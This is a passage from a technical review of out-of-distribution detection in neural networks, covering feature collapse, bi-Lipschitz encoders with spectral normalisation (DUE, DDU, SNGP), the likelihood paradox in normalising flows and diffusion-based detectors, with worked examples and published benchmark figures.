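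They then tested what collapse does to a detector, using "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. A plain softmax classifier was certain everywhere except along the boundary between the crescents. A Gaussian process becomes less certain as features move away from the training features, but when one replaced the softmax layer on an ordinary fully connected network, the model stayed certain far from both crescents. When the Gaussian process was used on a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, the model was certain on the crescents and uncertain between and beyond them. They called this combination DUE, for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation.

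### Why training can reward collapse

In these Gaussian-process models, the training objective itself rewards collapse. The encoder and the output layer train together, and once the model fits the training data, the main term left to reduce is

$$\log\lvert K + \sigma^2 I\rvert$$

where $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of training inputs in feature space and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. For two training inputs with similarity $k$, the determinant is $(1+\sigma^2)^2 - k^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, the term is about 0.02 when the two feature vectors are far apart ($k=0$) and about −3.9 when they coincide ($k=1$). Lower is better, so the optimiser gains by moving features together.

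An ordinary softmax classifier has no such term. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) attributes collapse in such classifiers to shortcuts, because features built on a few spurious patterns may not respond to a shift at all.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained encoders, using CIFAR-10 photographs as ID and house numbers as OOD. One Gaussian-process method, SV-DKL, had an AUROC of 0.498 on a VGG-19, a convolutional network without residual connections, and 0.959 on a Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation. Another, GPDNN, rose from 0.876 to 0.958 with the same change. But the two networks differ in much more than the constraint, and an ordinary Wide ResNet with a softmax score reached 0.932, so replacing the VGG may account for most of the improvement.

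### The bi-Lipschitz condition

An encoder $f$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants $0 < L_1 \le L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$L_1 \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

The left inequality requires sensitivity. Inputs that are far apart must have features that are far apart, which rules out collapse. The right inequality requires smoothness, meaning that a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the features, and this helps the classifier generalise.

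A residual block computes $f(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose $g$ has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1, so that $\lVert g(x_1)-g(x_2)\rVert \le c\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \ge \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert - \lVert g(x_1)-g(x_2)\rVert \ge (1-c)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

and the same argument with a plus sign gives the upper limit $(1+c)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$. The block adds a correction to its input, and the correction is too weak to cancel the difference between two inputs. At $c = 1$ it can cancel the difference completely: if $g(x) = -x$, then $f(x) = 0$ for every input.

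Spectral normalisation is a way to keep $c$ small. A linear layer stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, and the usual activation function, ReLU, never increases a distance. During training, the software therefore rescales each matrix:

$$W \leftarrow W \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{c}{\sigma_{\max}(W)}\right)$$

Without the residual connection, this would not prevent collapse, since a function that maps everything to one point never stretches anything.

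Even in theory, the protection weakens with depth, because the constants of successive blocks multiply. For twelve blocks with $c = 0.5$, the bound allows a distance to shrink by a factor of up to $2^{12}$, or 4,096.

### Where real networks leave the guarantee

The Wide ResNet in these experiments turns a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, into 640 features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, proved that no function from a larger number of dimensions to a smaller one can be bi-Lipschitz. Their informal argument also gives a way to find collapsed pairs. At any image, at least 2,432 independent directions leave the 640 features unchanged to a first approximation. One can move the image a tiny step in one of these directions, recompute the directions, and step again without turning back. After $n$ steps of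 length $\varepsilon$, the image has moved about $n\varepsilon$, but its features have moved only about $n\varepsilon^2$. For a fixed total distance, smaller steps make the change in the features as small as one likes.

In a convolutional network, the loss happens where the network shrinks its feature maps. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual shrinking operations amount to an ordinary layer followed by decimation, which keeps only every second value, for example. Consider two rows of pixels:

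| Row | After keeping every second value |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The rows are 2.8 apart before decimation and identical after it, because decimation makes the rapid alternation in the second row indistinguishable from a constant. Signal engineers call this aliasing. It affects frequencies above half the sampling rate and leaves slower variation intact.

Smith and colleagues therefore give a weaker guarantee that does apply to networks with decimation. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant below 1 and low frequencies dominate the difference between two images, a residual block preserves a fixed share of their low-frequency distance. For a network that halves its resolution twice, "low" means below a quarter of the highest frequency in the original image. The guarantee covers the whole network only if low frequencies also dominate the difference at every intermediate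 stage before decimation. The researchers did not prove that this condition holds, and they doubt anyone can without further assumptions. The result does not cover unfamiliar inputs that differ mainly in fine texture.

Early methods limited the Lipschitz constants of convolutions but not those of batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of a feature map. In trained ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues measured Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 for batch normalisation, with 95% of channels above 1. DUE therefore limits the constants of these layers too.

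The caps are usually too loose for the proof. DUE uses a cap of 3, chosen as the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. With $c = 3$, the lower limit $1-c$ is −2, which rules nothing out because a distance is never negative. Smith and colleagues report that most work on these methods found that caps above 1 perform better. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, still runs one such method with a cap of 6.

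Despite this, *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) still lists the bi-Lipschitz property as an assumption that spectral normalisation satisfies. It also tries a simpler remedy, which is to append the raw input to the features: $\phi(x) = [f(x), x]$. This does guarantee sensitivity, because

$$\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert^2 = \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert^2 + \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 \ge \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2$$

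The theorem by Smith and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since $\phi$ has more dimensions than $x$. For photographs, however, the detector would again be comparing raw pixels.

The theorem also covers all possible inputs, while real images may occupy a much thinner set. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) takes advantage of this with an encoder that flattened the "Swiss roll", a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, into two dimensions while largely preserving distances along the sheet. Such an encoder can compress familiar data without collapse, but an OOD input may lie off the sheet, and preserving distances along the sheet does not determine where the encoder maps that input.

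### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

If the features do most of the work, a detector should not need a special output layer. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tested this idea against two elaborate predecessors, DUQ and SNGP. DUQ measures distance to class centres, and SNGP combines spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and a spectral cap of 3. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and scores an input by its total density:

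$$S_{\text{DDU}}(x) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it gives each class its own covariance matrix. Two small changes make the network more sensitive: leaky ReLU activations, which let a little of every negative value through, and average pooling in the shortcuts, which makes their output depend on every pixel.

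With CIFAR-10 as ID, DDU had an AUROC of 0.979 on house numbers and 0.913 on CIFAR-100. SNGP had 0.940 and 0.911. An ensemble of five networks, which takes five times as much compute to train, had 0.977 and 0.921. Results were much weaker on larger images. With ImageNet as ID and ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen to be difficult, as OOD, DDU had 0.594 on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.507 for softmax entropy.

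The researchers also varied the architecture and the score separately. All the networks in this table learned CIFAR-10, and the numbers are AUROCs:

| Network | Spectral normalisation | Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | No | Softmax entropy | 0.858 | 0.825 |
| VGG-16 | No | Feature density | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | Feature density | 0.896 | 0.864 |
| Wide ResNet | No | Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 |
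| Wide ResNet | No | Feature density | 0.961 | 0.909 |
| Wide ResNet | Yes | Feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 |

Spectral normalisation made little difference, except on house numbers with the Wide ResNet. Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that residual connections matter more. The table supports this only loosely, because softmax entropy improved even more than feature density when the Wide ResNet replaced the VGG. Feature density also beat softmax entropy by more on the VGG than on the Wide ResNet, so the VGG's features can't have collapsed entirely. The Wide ResNet was more accurate as a classifier (96.0% against 93.6%), which may explain part of the difference.

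*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls SNGP one of the strongest single-model methods. One of SNGP's weaknesses comes from its approximation of the Gaussian process, not from its encoder. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP was very uncertain in a region without training data when it had 1,000 examples elsewhere, but confident in the same region when it had a million. This happened because the approximation has a fixed number of parameters, which the extra data constrain more tightly.

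### Separating the ingredients

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) changed one component at a time in DUE and in NatPN, a density-based method. Residual connections with a Lipschitz constraint reduced feature collapse, and the researchers attribute most of the reduction to the residual connections. Training the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. In toy examples, features that didn't help separate the classes could still vanish completely.

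Reducing collapse did not always improve detection. The constraint helped on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images. Better general features improved detection more consistently. With CIFAR-100 as ID, pretraining on ImageNet raised DUE's average detection score from 80.0 without pretraining to 90.2, and NatPN's from 85.8 to 89.1.

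Forcing a network to keep uninformative features also lowered its accuracy in an experiment by Charpentier and colleagues, who trained on ordinary handwritten digits and tested on coloured ones. The constrained encoder had to register colour, and it classified the coloured digits less accurately. The researchers suggest that features irrelevant to the task can introduce spurious correlations. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the user wants the network to flag unusual colours or to read digits correctly in any colour.

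*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) adds spectral normalisation and then a residual connection to a small convolutional network. Several classifier heads read the same frozen features, and disagreement between them is treated as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The network had learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and house numbers were OOD. The AUROC was 0.544 for the plain network, 0.576 with spectral normalisation, and 0.628 with both components. The gain from spectral normalisation alone was smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy also rose, from 80.2% to 84.0%, so better features may again explain part of the gain. The AUROC fell from 0.305 to 0.202 for a detector that learned without labels, by looking for directions in which training features vanish.

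Spectral normalisation did better in a controlled test on tables of measurements. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) used 13 datasets with artificial targets so they could compute how uncertain a model should be at each point. All their networks already had residual connections. They measured distance preservation as the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances, using the closest quarter of input pairs.

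Spectral normalisation raised this correlation by 0.21 on average. Strong weight decay, included to test whether any regulariser would do the same, raised it by only 0.01. With spectral normalisation, uncertainty estimates improved for all four methods that read a single network's features, but not for ensembles. For two of the four, the improvement was larger where distances had become better preserved, which suggests that better preservation caused the improvement. Deeper networks preserved distances less well, as one would expect if each block can distort them.

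### Accuracy does not reveal collapse

A network's test accuracy doesn't show whether its features have collapsed. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks, each with two hidden layers of 17 units, on the two-moons data. One also had a layer that compares the features with a set of learned prototypes. Both reached about 99% accuracy, but when their features were projected onto two dimensions, the classes overlapped in the plain network and stayed separate in the one with the prototype layer.

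This picture shows only training classes, so it demonstrates a difference in the feature space but not a failure to detect an OOD input. The experiment by van Amersfoort and colleagues did measure detection. SV-DKL and GPDNN had accuracies of 93.6% and 93.7% on the unconstrained VGG-19, but one detected house numbers no better than chance, while the other had an AUROC of 0.876. Test log-likelihood also reflects how well calibrated the model's confidence is, but it can't replace an OOD test because, like accuracy, it depends only on familiar inputs.

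Detecting OOD inputs is also different from predicting when the model is likely to be wrong. A detector can flag a foggy street as unusual without indicating whether the model will interpret it correctly. Postels and colleagues tested error prediction by gradually changing the input, using synthetic corruptions of photographs and varying conditions in a driving simulator. The deterministic methods detected OOD inputs well, but their uncertainty tracked the model's errors poorly. Some ways of regularising the features also correlated only weakly with either ability.

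### Pixel distance and meaning

The bi-Lipschitz condition preserves the chosen distance between inputs. With spectral normalisation this is Euclidean distance, which for photographs is calculated from the squared differences between pixels. Postels and colleagues note that if the distance is badly chosen, such a constraint can make the network discard useful information or react too strongly to unimportant changes. Franchi and colleagues also object that in very high dimensions most examples are almost equally far apart.

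If a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening every value by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 5.5. Changing every value in a five-by-five-pixel patch by 0.5, which might alter a decisive detail, moves it only 4.3. An encoder with $L_1 = 0.5$ and $L_2 = 1.5$ must move the features by at least 2.8 in response to the brightening and can move them by at most 6.5 in response to the patch. The patch can therefore move the features further than the brightening does, but at most about 2.3 times as far.

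The ratio $L_2/L_1$ limits how far training can replace pixel distance with a more meaningful one. A tight constraint protects against collapse but ties feature distances to pixel distances. Loosening it allows more meaningful distances, which may be one reason that loose caps work better in practice, but it also allows collapse.

Wizgall and colleagues tested OOD detection when distance from the training data is not informative. They trained models on eleven chemical measurements of white wines and treated red wines as OOD. With all the wines included, a version of SNGP had an AUROC of 0.976 and an ensemble had 0.968. When they kept only white and red wines that were equally far from the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.547 for SNGP and 0.666 for the ensemble, although a classifier trained with red and white labels still reached 0.954. The remaining red wines had unusual combinations of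 measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. The experiment covered only one shift, and matching the wines by distance left an average of 134 of each colour.

Smoothness without good features doesn't help either. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* compared an ordinary Wide ResNet with three trained on adversarial examples, which makes a network much smoother. On house numbers, one version of its detector had an AUROC of 0.922 with the ordinary network and between 0.836 and 0.875 with the smoother ones. The smoother networks were also less accurate classifiers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of smoothness.

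### Reading an earlier layer

If collapse happens late in a network, a detector can avoid it by reading an earlier layer, and the developer need not retrain anything. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, give a rule for choosing the layer. Lee and colleagues had already found in 2018 that earlier layers can separate OOD inputs better. The new rule relies on neural collapse, the tendency of long training to draw all examples of a class towards one point. For each layer, they compute

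$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_T)}$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of features within classes and $\Sigma_T$ the covariance over all the training data. If the variance within classes is 1 and the total variance is 10, the ratio is 0.1. They treat anything below 0.2 as collapsed. Among the remaining layers, they choose the one where assigning each image to the nearest class mean gives the highest accuracy. They then compress that layer's output and fit a Gaussian process or a density model to it.

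A VGG-16 with this addition performed as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation, although the VGG has no residual connections. The VGG evidently still contained the information that distinguishes OOD inputs. The rule remains a proxy because it measures variation within familiar classes, and a layer could preserve all of that variation yet give an unfamiliar input the same representation as a familiar one.

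Jimenez and Katzfuss also change the definition of distance. In their version of the bi-Lipschitz condition, two inputs are a positive distance apart only if they differ in meaning. This answers the objection about pixels in principle, but nobody can compute such a distance directly, so in practice which differences count depends on the training labels.

### Other encoders and transformers

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) obtains sensitivity without residual connections, by bounding the singular values of the weight matrices and using activation functions such as leaky ReLU. Leaky ReLU keeps different negative inputs distinct, whereas a standard ReLU maps them all to zero. The theorem by Smith and colleagues applies to any encoder that reduces the number of dimensions, so this approach cannot guarantee sensitivity over the whole input space for such an encoder.

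Transformers, which underlie most current language models, also consist of residual blocks, but the proof for $x + g(x)$ does not carry over easily. Attention multiplies its inputs together, so capping the weight matrices doesn't limit how sharply $g$ responds to changes in its input unless the inputs are also limited in size.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) directly measures the sensitivity of pretrained language models. It takes two texts of the same length, counts the positions where their tokens (words or pieces of words) differ, and records how far the hidden state moves per changed token in the worst cases. Like pixel distance, this count does not reflect meaning. Replacing "increase" with "decrease" in a medical instruction can change a single token, and so can replacing "big" with "large".

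## Density models that learn pixel patterns instead of content

Some detectors model the images themselves instead of using a classifier. They use a generative model, which learns a probability density $p(x)$ over its training data, and flag inputs with a low log-likelihood $\log p(x)$. This requires no class labels. Likelihood seemed like a natural measure of familiarity because a density must integrate to one, so a model cannot raise it everywhere at once.

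Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a density model could assign higher likelihood to images from an unfamiliar dataset than to images from the dataset it was trained on. They trained Glow, an image generator, on one dataset and computed the likelihood of images from another. The results below are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in an image, so lower numbers mean more likely images.

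| Trained on | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house-number image had a density roughly $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test photograph.

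Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, had the same problem. It depended on which dataset the model was trained on. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of 0.055 for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, but 0.991 when they swapped the datasets. Reversing the score would fix detection in the first case but make it fail when the datasets are swapped.

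### Flows and coupling layers

Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible function $g$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $z = g(x)$ of the same length. Training adjusts $g$ so that the vectors follow a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact likelihood:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|$$

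The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much $g$ stretches space. In one dimension, if $g$ doubles every distance, the density at $x$ is twice the density at $g(x)$, because the same probability occupies half the length around $x$.

When Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10, as a detector needs, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. The volume term can't be the whole cause, because a Glow model whose volume term was the same for every image still assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10.

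Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the flow's building blocks, called coupling layers. A coupling layer uses a mask to split the pixels into two groups. It copies one group, $x_{\text{id}}$, and changes the other:

$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big) \odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and a neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the copied pixels. The layer's volume term is the sum of the values in $s$, so training favours large scales. But a large scale magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and the Gaussian term penalises large values. The layer can use a large $s$ without a large penalty only if $-t$ is close to $x_{\text{change}}$, which requires the network to predict the masked pixels from the copied ones.

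Suppose a flow has a single layer and its prediction for one pixel is off by $e$. Apart from a constant, that pixel adds $s - e^2 \exp(2s)/2$ to the log-likelihood, where $s$ is the log of the scale factor the flow applies to the error. This contribution is largest at $s = -\ln|e|$, where it is about 1.8 for an error of 0.1 and 4.1 for an error of 0.01. The likelihood of an image then mostly reflects how predictable its pixels are.

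Kirichenko and colleagues identified two ways in which flows predict masked pixels, both of which also work on unfamiliar images. One is to copy neighbouring pixels. The usual checkerboard mask hides every other pixel, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, which in most pictures are similar in colour. A flow trained on clothing could fill in handwritten digits this way. Its scales were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of one colour, which may explain why simple images such as house numbers get high likelihoods.

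The other way is for the layers to pass information to each other. The researchers showed this using masks that alternately hide the top and bottom halves of the image. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next two reconstructed their hidden halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The model had trained only on clothing, so it could not have learned to infer the top of a digit from its bottom. Instead, the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer uses it to reconstruct the top. The researchers call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

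### Changing the architecture

If these mechanisms cause the failure, blocking them should improve detection. Kirichenko and colleagues first replaced the checkerboard with the half-image masks, which hide a pixel's neighbours but allow co-adaptation. The ranking improved, but unfamiliar images still had higher likelihoods on average. They then designed a "cycle-mask", which divides the image into quadrants. Information from each quadrant must pass through several layers before it can help predict that quadrant. With this mask, clothing images received higher likelihoods than digits, but a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, still gave faces a slightly lower likelihood than house numbers.

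Another change added a bottleneck to the network that computes $s$ and $t$, so that it could no longer reproduce its input in detail. In the model trained on clothing, narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of digits without changing the likelihood of clothing. They also helped the model trained on CelebA, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

The original flows had the capacity to separate the datasets. When the researchers trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two clearly, but its likelihoods for house numbers remained similar to those for CIFAR-10. They also proved that one can make any bounded density arbitrarily high at any finite set of images outside the training set without changing its values on the training images. The training objective therefore cannot determine the likelihood of unfamiliar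 images, and the information-bottleneck theorems have the same gap.

### The same kind of flow on pixels and on embeddings

Kirichenko and colleagues then tested directly whether more meaningful inputs help. They passed the images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP flows on the resulting embeddings, which are feature vectors of 1,792 numbers. The AUROCs were:

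| Trained on | OOD images | Flow on pixels | Flow on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | above 0.999 |
| CelebA | House numbers | 0.063 | above 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | above 0.999 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | above 0.999 |
| House numbers | CelebA | 0.990 | above 0.999 |

The embeddings have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so a high number of dimensions alone can't explain the failure on pixels. But the inputs aren't the only difference between the two sets of flows. The pixel flows used convolutional networks to compute $s$ and $t$, while the embedding flows used fully connected ones. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) mentions an experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues in which switching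 to fully connected networks alone improved detection with Glow on pixels. The switch probably accounts for only part of the large gain seen with embeddings.

The embeddings did not solve the original problem either. The flow's AUROC of 0.733 on house numbers was well above chance, but DDU reached 0.979 on the same pair of datasets. DDU's encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, whereas EfficientNet was trained on ImageNet. The two experiments also used different density models, so we can't tell from them whether the flow scored lower because of its encoder or because of the density model.

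### Typical sets or estimation error

Kirichenko and colleagues' account concerns coupling layers, which neither PixelCNN nor the variational autoencoder has. A more general explanation is that unfamiliar images may have high density even under the true distribution. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ away from it, in a region called the typical set. House numbers could lie nearer the centre, where the density is high but the volume is so small that samples almost never fall there.

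Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, added that even a simple multivariate Gaussian can reproduce the failures of deep models. They argued that ranking inputs wrongly by likelihood doesn't prove that a model is badly fitted.

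Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation and blame estimation error. They argue that even infinitely many samples from the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never include a house number, so house numbers should have zero density under it. If the two distributions did overlap, no detector could separate them perfectly. The typical set is also an arbitrary choice. For long sequences of independent digits, each with a 75% chance of being 1, the all-ones sequence lies outside the typical set, although it is more probable than any single sequence inside it. Replacing one of the sequences inside with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability.

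Their numerical example shows how small the estimation error can be. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 0.01% of the probability onto 100 house numbers. Each house number then has probability

$$\frac{0.0001}{100} = 10^{-6}$$

while each genuine image has slightly less, $0.9999 \times 10^{-6}$. Every house number now outranks every genuine image. The average log-likelihood on genuine images falls by only 0.0001, and the model generates a house number once in 10,000 samples. Neither standard test of a generative model would be likely to reveal the error.

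Zhang and colleagues concede that the assumption that the distributions do not overlap cannot be tested. But their account fits well with the coupling-layer experiments, in which the training objective did not determine the density of unfamiliar images and the architecture influenced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typicality tests may succeed because they correct a known bias of the models, rather than because the typical set is the right way to define familiar images.

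### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that removing all estimation error would still not be enough. A density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it changes when one measures the same data on another scale. For an invertible function $f$ of one variable,

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

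Let $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, and compare two points:

| Scale | Density at $x = 0.1$ | Density at $x = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 |

On the original scale, 0.1 looks like the anomaly because it has the lower density. Squaring $x$ applies its cumulative distribution function, which makes the density uniform, so no density threshold can separate 0.1 from 0.9. On the $x^4$ scale, 0.9 looks like the anomaly. All three scales carry the same information, since $x$ can be recovered exactly from each.

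Pixel values are only one way to represent a scene, and probability theory does not single them out as the right one. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, whether an input is judged out-of-distribution should not depend on the choice of representation. Density thresholds violate this principle, and so do typicality tests, which accept every point when the representation makes the density uniform.

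Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of scale can raise a density of zero, so images that are impossible under the true distribution always rank last. Le Lan and Dinh do assume a positive density everywhere. The reply holds for a perfect model of non-overlapping distributions, but not for the flows people actually train, because a flow with a Gaussian base gives every input a positive density and a change of scale can reorder those values.

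*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), states that a density threshold is the best possible detector when OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. If $p$ is the density of in-distribution inputs and $q$ is the density of OOD inputs, the optimal score ranks inputs by the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. When $q$ is constant, only $p(x)$ affects the ranking. Using density alone in a given space therefore assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly there. Meaningful features may help partly because they make this assumption more reasonable than it is for pixels.

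### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from their training data, have since become the leading image generators. They have reduced the problem for detectors but not eliminated it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports that likelihoods computed from diffusion models have the same limitations as other likelihoods. Most diffusion-based detectors instead add noise to an input, let the model remove it, and measure the reconstruction error. This works only if the model restores familiar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones.

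Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, proved that this assumption can fail even for an ideal denoiser. They split the average error on OOD inputs minus the average error on ID inputs into two parts:

$$\Delta = B + M, \qquad M \ge 0$$

$M$ is the extra error from using a denoiser meant for other data. $B$ is how much harder OOD inputs are to denoise than in-distribution inputs, measured by the difference in the errors that remain when each kind of data has its own ideal denoiser. If OOD inputs are easy enough to denoise, $B$ is negative and larger in magnitude than $M$.

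Suppose the familiar data are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 4, the unfamiliar data have mean 0 and variance 0.25, and the noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser for the familiar data multiplies each noisy value by 0.8. Its average squared error is 0.80 on familiar numbers and 0.65 on unfamiliar ones. Here $B = 0.20 - 0.80 = -0.60$ and $M = 0.45$, so $\Delta = -0.15$ and the score wrongly rates the less varied, unfamiliar data as more familiar, as it does with images of house numbers.

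Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a second signal from inside the denoiser. They nudge the noisy input in random directions and measure how much the features of an intermediate layer change. They choose the layer without OOD data by checking which one best separates in-distribution images from rotated and flipped copies. The combination raised average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier method on their main benchmark.

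### Reconstruction and likelihood in feature space

Another approach is to reconstruct a classifier's features instead of pixels. In *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Yang, Cheng and colleagues took features from five depths of an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet, added noise, and trained a diffusion model to restore the original features. With CIFAR-10 as ID and seven other datasets as OOD, squared reconstruction error gave an average AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.782 for a diffusion model on pixels. Comparing the directions of the original and restored feature vectors raised the average to 0.997.

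Good features alone did not guarantee this result. An ordinary autoencoder, which compresses and then reconstructs its input, averaged only 0.812 on the CIFAR-10 features. With CelebA as the ID dataset, it averaged 0.417, worse than chance, while the feature diffusion model exceeded 0.999. A reconstruction score can therefore rate OOD images as more typical than ID images in feature space too. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the encoder.

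Likelihood in feature space has had mixed results. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of ResNet-18 classifiers and used it to compute likelihoods. The table compares the AUROCs of these likelihoods with those of two simpler scores on the same features. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet-200, near OOD | ImageNet-200, far OOD |
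|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion likelihood performed nearly as well as the leading detectors. On ImageNet-200, it was barely better than chance for near OOD inputs, and worse than even a single Gaussian. The nearest-neighbour score did well with the same features, so the features were not the problem. The researchers suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes.

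The wrong ranking remains an open problem for flows on pixels. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still cites it as the reason that generative models detect OOD inputs less well than dedicated discriminative models. In their wider critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues conclude that generative detectors have their own fundamental limitations.

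Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects the ranking without retraining the flow. The method compares each input with stored familiar examples and disturbs it more the less it resembles them, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images. The correction works even when the flow receives only noise instead of the image. The information about what is familiar must then come from the comparison with stored examples, and the flow's likelihood reflects only how strong the disturbance was.

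## Measuring whether the features contain the difference

When a detector has a low AUROC, either the encoder has discarded the difference between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or the detector's score doesn't capture it. A supervised probe helps tell these cases apart. Researchers freeze the encoder, compute features for a sample of ID and OOD inputs, train a small classifier on the ID/OOD labels, and measure its AUROC on held-out inputs. They then compare this AUROC with those of detectors that had no OOD labels.

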